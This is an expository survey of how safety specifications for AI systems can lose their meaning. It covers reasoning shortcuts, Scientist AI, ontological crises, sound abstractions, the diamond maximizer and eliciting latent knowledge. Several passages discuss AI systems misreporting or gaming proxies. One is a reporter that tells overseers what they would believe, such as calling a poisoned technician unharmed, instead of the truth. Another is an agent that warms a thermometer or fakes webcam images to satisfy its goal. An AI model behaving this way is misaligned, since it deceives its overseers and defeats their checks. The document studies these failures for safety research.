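The proof covers only the first part, and testing N gives only a rough estimate of the size of the second. Even if N is right on 99 percent of ordinary photographs, that figure is an average over those photographs, whereas the second part depends on which situations the planner brings about.

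The problem is worse when D and the specification both use the same network N. If D stops exactly when N detects a pedestrian, then "D stops whenever N detects a pedestrian" is true by construction. The solver would confirm it even if N responded only to red lights.

### Fifty-nine wrong ways to read four digits

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but gets the underlying concepts wrong. In their simplest example, a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and a logical layer adds two of them. The training data consist of two pairs of images, each labelled only with its total: a 4 and a 5 (total 9), and a 3 and a 2 (total 5).

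The network could read the image of the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, and the total would then fix how it had to read the 5, which makes 10 possibilities for that pair. It could read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which makes 6 possibilities for the other pair. So there are 10 × 6 = 60 ways to read the four images that make both totals correct. In one of them, it reads the 4 as a 9 and the 5 as a 0. Checking the totals can't distinguish the intended reading from the 59 unintended ones.

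Training on more sums reduces the number of possible readings. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained several systems on images of the digits 0 to 4, using only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If the network may answer only with digits from 0 to 4, the other two sums leave three possible readings of the images of 2, 3 and 4.

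| Image | Intended reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A system that has learned either of the unintended readings gets every 2, 3 and 4 wrong, so it would recognise 40 percent of the images if the five digits were equally common. The best systems that Takemura and Inoue tested scored 41 percent.

Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, rules out both unintended readings. Takemura and Inoue also tried adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table gives the percentage of digits that some of the systems recognised. MatLP is Takemura and Inoue's own method.

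| System | Four sums | Five sums | Seven sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last three systems did badly even when only one reading fitted the data. This is consistent with the theory. Marconato and colleagues cite a theorem that if no unintended reading fits, and the system's logical layer meets a technical condition, a system that fits the training answers perfectly must have the right concepts. But training may not produce a perfect fit, and in these cases it presumably didn't. An engineer therefore has to worry about whether training finds the right concepts, as well as whether her data exclude the wrong ones.

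The first worry disappears when the task includes sums of every possible pair of digits. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes this version of the task as provably free of shortcuts. When one network reads both images, shortcuts are ruled out because the sum 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the reading of 0, and adding 0 to each other digit then fixes the rest.

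### When more data do not help

Arithmetic is unusually helpful because changing a digit nearly always changes the total. The driving rule is less helpful because a red light and a pedestrian both require the car to stop, so a network that confuses them still gets every action right.

These two concepts allow four scenes: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The network has to read the first scene correctly, because it is the only one in which the car may go. The car must stop in the other three, so the network can read each of them as any of the three and still give the right answer. This allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are unintended. All 27 fit the training data, however often each scene appears in it. In general, M combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer multiply the number of readings by M to the power M.

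The design of the network can reduce the number of unintended readings. Marconato and colleagues consider two binary digits and a label that records whether they differ. A network that processes both digits together can learn any of 15 unintended readings. If it must process each digit separately, the only unintended reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

A shortcut may do no damage until the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the confused network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Because the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance would drive on when there were people in the road. The same could happen in the laboratory if engineers trained the robot arm to stop for humans and for glassware, and the owners later allowed it to push glassware aside. If "human" and "glassware" had been interchangeable during training,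 the arm might no longer stop for the technician.

A network can also satisfy a rule by never classifying the rule's condition as met. For example, an arm that never stops satisfies "If a human is within reach, the arm stops" as long as the network never classifies anything as human. Takemura and Inoue tested for this type of failure by removing every label for the digit 6 from the training data and supplying instead the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down.

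Four of the seven systems that used the rule recognised 0.0 percent of the 6s. They mostly satisfied the rule by not classifying the upside-down images as 9s. Semantic Loss did this every time, so it satisfied the rule perfectly without learning to recognise 6s. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7 percent of the 6s, although it had scored no more than 1 percent on the sums. NeurASP, which did well on the sums once it had enough of them, was among the four that failed. MatLP did reasonably well on both tasks, recognising 92.3 percent of the 6s. These are small tests with handwritten digits, and Takemura and Inoue leave open whether the results extend to realistic images.

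### A few labelled examples

The obvious remedy is to tell the network what some of the images show. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that it may need surprisingly few labels if it uses them well. Their networks turn each image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype, and a new image probably belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest:

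P(concept c | image) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d²)

Here d_c is the distance from the image to the prototype of c, and the sum runs over all competing concepts. Training moves the points so that the predictions satisfy the rules, but how strongly it moves an image towards each prototype depends on how close the image already is. Training therefore tends to favour an interpretation in which similar images get the same label.

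On a restricted version of the digit sums, DeepProbLog alone recognised 8 percent of the digits. With prototypes and one labelled image of each digit, it recognised 97 percent. The labels helped less without prototypes. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained an ordinary network on the same images and more than 150 altered copies of them, it recognised 64 percent. On pictures of coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's accuracy on the concepts from 39 to 94 percent, and ordinary pretraining did almost as well.

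The results for real traffic are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 driving scenes with 21 concepts each. They measured success with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a system finds every instance of a concept and raises no false alarms. The average score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, which is still far too low to base a safety proof on those concepts.

Performance also falls if a concept has no labelled example. In the test with coloured shapes, the F1 score was 0.94 with an example of every concept, 0.65 when one concept had none and 0.42 when two had none. For each missing concept, the system used a guessed prototype, placed somewhere among the known ones. It at least had the information that these concepts existed, which engineers will lack for the distinctions that open texture concerns.

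The formula for prototypes has a more basic problem with unfamiliar cases, because it depends only on the difference between an image's squared distances from the prototypes. Suppose the two prototypes are "human" and "equipment". If an image's squared distances from them are 1 and 4, the probability of "human" is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95 percent. If the squared distances are 100 and 103, the probability is the same. The first image might be an ordinary hand, and the second might be the technician's wired artificial hand. The network would classify both with equal confidence, even though the artificial hand resembles neither prototype.

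### Keeping more than one reading

An engineer could also keep several readings instead of choosing one. With Takemura and Inoue's four sums, she might train three networks, each of which learns a different reading from the table above, and average their answers. The average would put all its probability on one digit for any image of a 0 or 1, but would divide it equally among 2, 3 and 4 for an image of a 2. Marconato and colleagues explain that such uncertainty can reveal which concepts a shortcut has affected. The engineer can also use it to decide what to label, since a single labelled 2 would eliminate both unintended readings.

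The HappyFaces benchmark of 2022 posed a similar problem with photographs. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces had the word "sad", so the labels fitted both the expression and the word. Other, unlabelled pictures combined smiles with "sad" and unsmiling faces with "happy". A system had to produce a classifier for each feature instead of silently choosing one feature.

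This is the machine version of the problem with "mother", where medicine separated features that had always gone together. If one network has learned to recognise humans by their warmth and another by their shape, they will classify a warm incubator differently, and the difference can alert somebody before the arm moves. But networks trained on the same data often rely on the same feature, in which case they will make the same mistake and comparing them won't reveal it.

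### Sentences as variables

Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, whose variables are true-or-false sentences that anyone can read. The difficulty is making sure that the probability the machine assigns to a sentence about harm to humans reflects harm to humans rather than something that merely occurs with it in the data.

Bengio and colleagues would sort the data before training into two kinds of record, a step called contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Nearly all ordinary text becomes communication acts. For example, one record would be that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true even though the society's claim is false. Bengio and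 colleagues set out what contextualization has to achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.

A system trained only on who said what might learn only how people talk. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require a component called the Explainer to propose x itself as part of the explanation whenever a record shows that somebody asserted x. The Predictor then assigns a probability that x is true, and training adjusts this probability according to how well x helps to explain the records.

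Suppose x is "The vapour made the technician ill", with a probability of 0.5 before any evidence. Her supervisor writes that nobody fell ill. He would write this with probability 0.8 if it were true, and with probability 0.4 if the vapour had made her ill. A nurse's notes record a headache, which had a probability of 0.6 if the vapour had made the technician ill and 0.05 otherwise. If the two records are independent given the truth about x, the calculation is:

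P(x | both records) = (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.86

The system would conclude that the vapour probably made her ill, although the only written statement on the subject denies it.

Bengio and colleagues expect each sentence to get its meaning from all the evidence it helps to explain, which they call semantic anchoring. This evidence includes paraphrases, translations, measurements, and other sentences that imply or contradict it. If the variable labelled "The technician was ill" actually tracked whether anyone had filed an accident report, it would explain the supervisor's paperwork well but not the nurse's notes, the technician's absence from work or what she told her family. The system would need extra assumptions to explain these, which would make this reading less probable under its prior because the prior favours shorter descriptions of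 the world.

This resembles the fifth sum in the digit experiment, which excluded readings that had fitted the first four. Human language provides far more constraints than a few sums, so semantic anchoring probably works well for ordinary uses of common words. But semantic anchoring is still an argument about what training should produce, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. They propose testing whether a trained Predictor gives the same answers to paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "x" from "someone asserted x". These tests should catch a crude misreading, but they could miss one that is consistent across paraphrases and differs from the intended meaning only in cases the tests don't cover.

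### Doubt about what a sentence means

Some sentences will remain ambiguous, and Bengio and colleagues want the system to express the ambiguity as probability. They say a Predictor has semantic coverage if it confidently excludes the intended reading of a sentence only when the data logically rule that reading out.

Suppose a plan has a 0.1 probability of giving the technician a headache and a 0.001 probability of burning her, and never does both. The Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to a reading of "harm" that includes headaches and 0.4 to one that doesn't, so its probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.101 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.061. This is 61 times as high as the 0.001 it would give if it were certain of the narrower reading, so a guardrail that withholds risky answers would be more cautious.

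This is an advantage over a formula or a single neural predicate, each of which is fixed to one reading, but it depends on the Predictor giving the broader reading a reasonable weight. Bengio and colleagues have a separate condition, epistemic caution, that limits overconfidence. At a level of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a sentence a probability above 0.95 when the ideal calculation from the same data would give less than 0.9. The condition therefore keeps the Predictor close to the ideal calculation, but it does not ensure that the ideal calculation is itself uncertain about what a word means.

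### A sentence that nothing settles

The scheme handles open texture less well. Bengio and colleagues assume that every valid sentence describes a determinate property of the world, so it is either true or false in each possible world. Because people dispute this for some sentences, they record contested claims as communication acts, and they add that their guarantees of accuracy apply only to determinate claims.

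If the technician's wired hand has no sense of touch and the owners replace it within the hour, crushing it causes her no pain or loss of income, either of which would be harm in any case. On Waismann's account, the sentence "Crushing the technician's wired hand harms her" may then be neither true nor false until people decide. The framework has no value for "not settled", so it has to treat the sentence as true in some possible worlds and false in others. This is exactly how it treats "The vapour made the technician ill", which is already true or false even if nobody has found out which.

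Semantic coverage doesn't repair this, because it protects the intended reading of a sentence, and whoever wrote "harm" into the specification had never thought of wired hands and had no intention about them. A Predictor that was 99 percent sure the crushed hand was only damaged equipment would therefore not exclude any reading the designers intended. It might not conflict with the evidence either, because two definitions of "harm" that differ only over wired hands fit all the records from before such hands existed. The preference for short descriptions might still favour one definition, but brevity is a poor reason for deciding whether the technician has been harmed.

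Treating an unsettled case as an unknown one could still be a good policy for the guardrail. If a plan has a 0.1 probability of crushing the hand, and the Predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to the sentence that this is harm, the plan's estimated risk rises by 0.05, which may be enough to stop the plan. But the framework doesn't require the Predictor to be uncertain. If the Predictor is confident that the hand is equipment, the estimated risk doesn't rise and the policy fails.

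The engineer could replace the sentence with one that has an answer, such as "The laboratory's safety committee would call this harm". The Predictor can estimate how the committee would vote, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantees could then apply. But the specification would now depend on the committee's judgment, which might change with the order in which its members heard of the cases, as with the islanders and the aeroplane.

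Without such a replacement, the probabilities give the engineer little help in deciding what to do next. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.5 to both "The vapour made the technician ill" and "Crushing her wired hand harms her". A blood test may settle the first, but further tests may be useless for the second, because no one has decided whether this counts as harm.

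## What happens to a predicate when the model's ontology changes?

Suppose the engineer has grounded every predicate in her specification, and the laboratory's owners then install a better world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, gives a simple example of the problem this can cause. Programmers give an AI system the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The system models the world as atoms, and temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to write down. Then the programmers replace this model with a quantum one, which may not refer to atoms at all. The new model predicts better, but it is unclear how to evaluate the goal in any of its states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the system can't plan until someone or something resolves it.

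A designer could avoid this problem by writing the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing whatever model the system uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reading is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world. "The thermometer shows 20 °C" would still make sense in the quantum model, but a system could make it true by warming the thermometer and leaving the room cold.

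### Translating states instead of goals

De Blanc keeps the old goal and translates the new model's states into old ones. A translation map φ takes each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states. If P is a predicate on the old states, the engineer can evaluate it in a new state by applying φ and then P. This gives her a predicate on the new states, written P∘φ, and she doesn't have to redefine anything, though all the difficulty lies in finding φ.

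De Blanc wants φ to depend on how the two models behave and not on what anybody has called their states. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. He also looks for a map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, and scores each pair of maps on two things:

- **Dynamics.** Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. It should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold with the models exchanged.
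- **Observations.** A state and its translation should produce the same sensor readings with the same probabilities.

The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite when the translated model gives probability 0 to something that can happen. A computer then searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total penalty.

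### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, a system starts with a model of a corridor as a row of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. A sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The system's goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points. The best map sends new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 to old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. It sends new cell 3, the one in the middle, to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. (The missing 0.001 is rounding.)

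A translated predicate's value in each new cell is the sum of the probabilities of the old cells where the predicate was true. De Blanc calculates this only for the goal, but his map also gives the other rows of this table.

| Predicate in the old model | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At neither end | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
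| In the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| In the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The predicate "at the right end" carries over exactly, because a sensor marks that position. If the map sent new cell 5 to one of the old middle cells, the translated model would give probability 0 to the reading the sensor produces there, and the penalty would be infinite. "At neither end" carries over for the same reason.

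No sensor marks the third cell. Old cells 2 and 3 produce the same reading, so confusing them does not increase the error on observations. Only their distances from the ends distinguish them. Old cell 3 is two steps from the left end and one from the right, while new cell 3 is two steps from both ends, which is true of no old cell.

There is no hidden fact about which old cell the new middle cell really is, so the figure of 0.496 is not the probability that it is the third. If an engineer counts any figure above one half as a yes, the middle cell is the second cell and not the third. But the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of de Blanc's map has the same penalty and swaps the two figures. With that map, the same rule makes the middle cell the third, so the answer depends on which of two equally good maps the search happens to find.

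De Blanc observes that translating from the new model to the old one and back nearly recovers the starting information, but this holds only for cells near the ends, not for those in the middle. After the round trip, a system that had been certain it was in new cell 3 would assign that cell a probability of only 0.276, less than it would assign the cells on either side (0.360 and 0.355).

He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and becomes intractable for large ones. It also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and replaced sensors. For safety predicates, the reliance on sensors is probably the most serious limit, because the predicates that came through the change intact were those that a sensor marked, and the laboratory has thermometers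 but no instrument that detects harm to humans.

### States that split, regroup or vanish

A change of ontology can affect a predicate in at least three ways, and the engineer needs a different test for each.

**An old state may split into several.** Suppose the laboratory's old model identifies a molecule only by which atoms are bonded to which, and the new model also records its three-dimensional shape. Methorphan has two mirror-image forms with the same bonds. Dextromethorphan is a common cough medicine, while levomethorphan is an opioid controlled under American law. The old model's single state for methorphan becomes two in the new model, much as relativity split Newton's "mass" into two quantities.

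The test is to list the finer states and ask whether they all deserve the same verdict. If they do, the predicate survives. The translation map can't be used for this test. Each new state falls inside a single old one, so P∘φ is always 0 or 1 and the translation looks perfect, but it assigns both forms of methorphan the old state's verdict. Sometimes the law or the purpose of the rule shows which finer states the predicate should cover. When neither does, the split has exposed open texture in the word.

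**States may regroup.** The laboratory's formula for Harm refers to intake(b, m), the amount of a substance a body has absorbed since yesterday. A new model might record the concentration in the blood instead. The same concentration could result from a large dose yesterday morning or a small one ten minutes ago, so one new state, like the middle cell of the corridor, overlaps several old ones. The engineer can test for this by looking for fractions in P∘φ. A fraction means the old predicate was true in some of the overlapping states and false in others. She may not need to preserve the old predicate, because the limit on intake was only a proxy for health, and a limit on concentration might be a better one.

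**The old objects may disappear.** Whether they do depends on whether any map lets the old model predict more than the sensor readings. Atoms remain, although they are not fundamental in quantum physics. Under ordinary conditions, physicists can find patterns in quantum fields that move, collide and form bonds as atoms were supposed to, so a predicate about atoms still has something to apply to.

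The predicate "rich in phlogiston" cannot be translated into modern chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and a careful laboratory might have kept anything rich in it away from the furnace. No substance in modern chemistry plays that role. But the reason for the rule was to keep things that burn easily away from fire. A modern chemist could write a new predicate for that purpose, but only if she knew what the purpose was.

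### When several translations fit

Some AI safety researchers use the term "model splintering" when old concepts, or goals that depend on them, stop being well defined in a new model. A better model can usually represent every situation the old one could, and more. Any new predicate that agrees with the old one in the situations both models can represent is a possible translation. The predicate has splintered if the simple candidates disagree about the additional situations, and is still well defined if they agree.

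Suppose the laboratory's first model records only whether a body is warm, and every warm body in its records is a human who can speak. The engineers then add a variable for speech and extend the model to rooms that contain incubators. In the original records, the warm bodies are the same ones that can speak, but the incubators are warm and cannot speak.

The disagreement can go unnoticed if the engineers make the same change in two stages. In the first stage, they extend the model to the other rooms while it still records only warmth. They can define "human" only by warmth, so the incubators count as human. In the second stage, the engineers add speech and look for a predicate that agrees with the first-stage definition. "Able to speak" no longer qualifies, because it excludes the incubators. If the engineers had gone back to the original records, both candidates would still have fitted,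 and they would have seen that they had to choose. Repeated translation can therefore make a limitation of an intermediate model part of the definition.

### Does an old safety proof still hold?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models as well as specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places near the top of that scale models that somebody has formally verified as sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed one can do. It has three ingredients besides the detailed model, whose states change according to a rule f:

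- a set of simpler states
- a relation a, which links each detailed state to one or more simpler states
- a rule g for how the simpler states change

The abstraction is sound if taking a step with f and then simplifying always gives an outcome covered by the outcome of simplifying first and then taking a step with g. This condition concerns only how states change, so a proof can still fail if nothing connects a predicate on the simpler states with a predicate on the detailed ones.

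Methorphan has two forms that differ only in shape, one a cough medicine and the other a controlled opioid. In a detailed model of a reaction that makes methorphan, one run produces each form with probability 0.15 and otherwise produces nothing. A simpler model ignores shape, so it has a single product M, which appears with probability 0.3. This abstraction is sound. But if an engineer who wants cough medicine marks M as not controlled, a verifier will correctly prove that the simpler model has no chance of producing a controlled substance, even though the real chance is 0.15.

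If she marks M as controlled instead, the verifier will report a 30 percent chance. This overstates the danger but is still a valid upper bound. A safety proof therefore needs a condition on meaning as well as on dynamics. Whenever a detailed state is controlled or harmful, every simpler state linked to it must count as controlled or harmful too.

Researchers who build abstractions for robots state such conditions explicitly. Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, review a standard relation between two models. The starting states must correspond, and corresponding states must have the same labels (the predicates that hold in them) and lead to corresponding probabilities for the next state. Any way of controlling the simpler model then has a counterpart in the detailed one, such that each sequence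 of labels has the same probability in both models. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) uses a one-way relation of this kind. If the simpler model stays safe with a probability above 0.9, for example, so does the detailed model.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) contains a small result that suggests dynamics alone could not determine the labels. Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same label and can keep moving to bisimilar states with matching probabilities. If every state has the same label, all of them are bisimilar, however differently they are connected. Bisimilarity can therefore distinguish states only after someone has given some of them different labels.

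Recent work has made the dynamics easier to obtain. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds abstractions from noisy observations of a system, without needing its equations. The method assumes that the noise in each variable is independent and that there is a known limit on how sharply the system can respond to small changes. In tests that included swinging up a pendulum and steering a simple vehicle, it certified success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than an earlier method did.

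Nazeri and colleagues take the labels as given, but their rule for transferring them is suitably cautious. A simpler state gets a label only if every detailed state inside it has that label, and gets the opposite label only if none of them do. M would get neither "controlled" nor "not controlled", so no proof could rely on its being harmless.

In practice a translation is often only approximately right, and small errors accumulate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan proven safe for n steps in that model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) reports that one common kind of approximate match between states limits the error for properties with a fixed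 time horizon. The laboratory's specification has no fixed horizon because it bounds the probability of ever reaching a harmful state.

A predicate can also keep its meaning when a proof that uses it fails. In the four-cell model of the corridor, three moves to the right always take a system from the left end to the right end, but in the five-cell model they leave it one cell short. "At the right end" means the same thing in both models, but the old proof that the system gets there in three moves is worthless because the four-cell model was never a sound abstraction of the real corridor. Owners usually replace a model because it made wrong predictions, so they should expect to redo their proofs as well as check their predicates.

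Building the world model on fundamental physics would make such replacements rarer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the best current theories seem completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification could require the AI system to stay inside them. The model's dynamics might then never need revising, though they would require an immense amount of computation. Someone would still have to specify which arrangements of particles are humans.

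### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

Even a goal that looks exact can have this problem. In *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A related article, *ontology identification*, explains why this definition does not solve the problem.

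The article starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives more weight to those that predict well. Each program predicts, say, what a webcam will show. One might contain a complete atomic model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. Asking AIXI for pictures of diamonds wouldn't help, since the easiest way to get them is to put pictures in front of the webcam.

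Suppose instead that the designers, who know about atoms but not nuclei, fix the ontology in advance. Every hypothesis the agent can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms, in which type 6 is carbon, so counting diamonds is simple. But in the real universe a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and people would expect a sensible agent to start counting atoms of that kind instead. *Ontology identification* calls this the utility rebinding problem, and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it.

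Some people object that an agent like this would never have an ontological crisis. If its goal and its initial probabilities are both written in one ontology, no evidence can make it adopt another, because it has no hypotheses in any other. It will either predict worse and worse or model the new observations using its original ontology, and its goal stays well defined in both cases. On this view, de Blanc's crisis arises only because someone replaces the agent's ontology.

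The objection is correct about how such an agent would work, but the agent with indivisible atoms shows why this is not reassuring. That agent would still have to explain the results of quantum experiments, and its simplest available explanation is that its webcam is connected to an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Its predicate for diamond would be true or false in every state it could represent, but would have nothing to do with the diamonds on Earth. People who make the objection accept that a goal may differ from what its designers intended. However, an agent that never leaves its ontology may give no sign of this problem, whereas a crisis would give somebody a chance to notice it.

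The objection also applies to only one kind of design. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that agents learn their world models in training rather than having engineers craft them. Such a model can change whenever training continues. According to *ontology identification*, such problems are likely to appear long before an AI system discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause one. A realistic system would also keep several levels of description, describing things in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If it kept the old level when it added a new one, the old predicates would still have variables to refer to. However, the article adds that there was no accepted theory of how to reason with probabilities across several levels.

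Rebinding can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so an agent that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether it counts as carbon. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that any nucleus with six protons does. That choice is harmless for diamonds. But if a new model describes people as collections of brain regions and cognitive abilities, a definition of "person" in those terms will imply an answer about chimpanzees, which have some of those regions and abilities but not others. An engineer who wrote that definition would be deciding how much chimpanzees matter, even if she thought she was only updating a variable.

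### A model without the familiar nodes

Instead of translating predicates by hand, the engineer could train the AI system to answer questions about its own model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this approach using the example of an AI-controlled vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. Another part, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal variables as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

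People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and reports what they show. For example, it might answer yes whenever the 38th and 187th variables are equal. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves the cameras showing a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

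The corridor had the same weakness, since observations fixed only the predicates that a sensor marked. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a similar formal description, in which the human's model and the AI's model share a set of possible observations but have different sets of states. If an odourless gas poisoned a technician in the laboratory while every camera showed her working normally, a human simulator would report that nobody had come to harm.

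Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider helping people to understand the world better, so that they could recognise more kinds of tampering. The hope is that people would add new variables to their picture of the world and keep "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the model that predicts best may simply discard those familiar variables, and then it's unclear how anybody could use it to say where the diamond is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this an ontology mismatch, and give several examples:

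- People think in terms of solid objects while the AI's model contains only atoms, or people think in terms of particles while it contains vibrating strings.
- The AI's model makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar laws of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes.
- The AI's model has a structure that people would not recognise as a set of concepts at all.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu think the physical examples are useful to reason about but unlikely to occur, and they worry most about the last kind. The tests for split, regrouped and vanished states would be hard to apply to that kind, because they depend on someone being able to list the new states and see how they relate to the old ones.

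A preference for simpler reporters may select the human simulator over the direct translator once the predictor's model is large enough. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, whereas the human simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning. But the definitions may get longer as the predictor's model grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Counting the people in a room is easy in a model made of solid bodies, harder with molecules and harder still with quantum fields. The same concern applies to Bengio and colleagues' semantic anchoring, which relies partly on a preference for short descriptions.

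Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggested that the right correspondence between an AI's model and a human's might be obvious once found, but they had no general procedure for recognising it. ARC, the research group that published their report, describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that part of the problem remains even when the AI and its developers use the same variables and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Suppose the developers' feedback is always correct in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may still produce one that simulates the developers' judgments instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the developers make mistakes in training that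 follow a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system will simulate their judgments.

The theorem shows that correct answers in training can't guarantee honesty on their own. It does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internal workings, or methods that happen to favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues leave ontology mismatch for future work, and ask what it would mean for a system to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model. If a system's model has no people in it, for example, the system has no belief to report or conceal when asked whether anybody has come to harm.

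*Math for AI safety* describes a more encouraging theorem about recovering a model from behaviour, using tests in which researchers know an agent's goal and observe how it responds when they change parts of its environment or hide them from view. If the agent always chooses nearly as well as possible, researchers can use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its goal. The error shrinks to zero as the agent's choices approach the best possible. The recovered model would be valuable for checking dynamics, but it is in the researchers' own terms because they have to choose which variables to change. The agent's internal states may divide the world differently.

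*Core assumptions of elk* argues that the whole approach depends on a yes to that question, at least for the concepts people ask about. If "diamond" is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for humans, there is something in its model for a direct translator to find. If it isn't, there may be no difference, from a human point of view, between translating the model and imitating a person. (The theory of natural latents tries to say when two good models must have a concept in common.)

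## Are there concepts that every good model must share?

An engineer could replace an AI's world model with less worry if she knew that every good model had to contain the concepts in her specification. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks something like this is true of most human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that a concept usually summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that very different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries.

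A gas in a box shows why this might happen. As Wentworth explains in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his research, the molecules collide chaotically, and every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. Soon the only facts that help predict the gas are the ones that collisions don't change: its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. A person, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all need these facts, because the gas determines which facts remain useful.

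### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one model must also exist in another. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.
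- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

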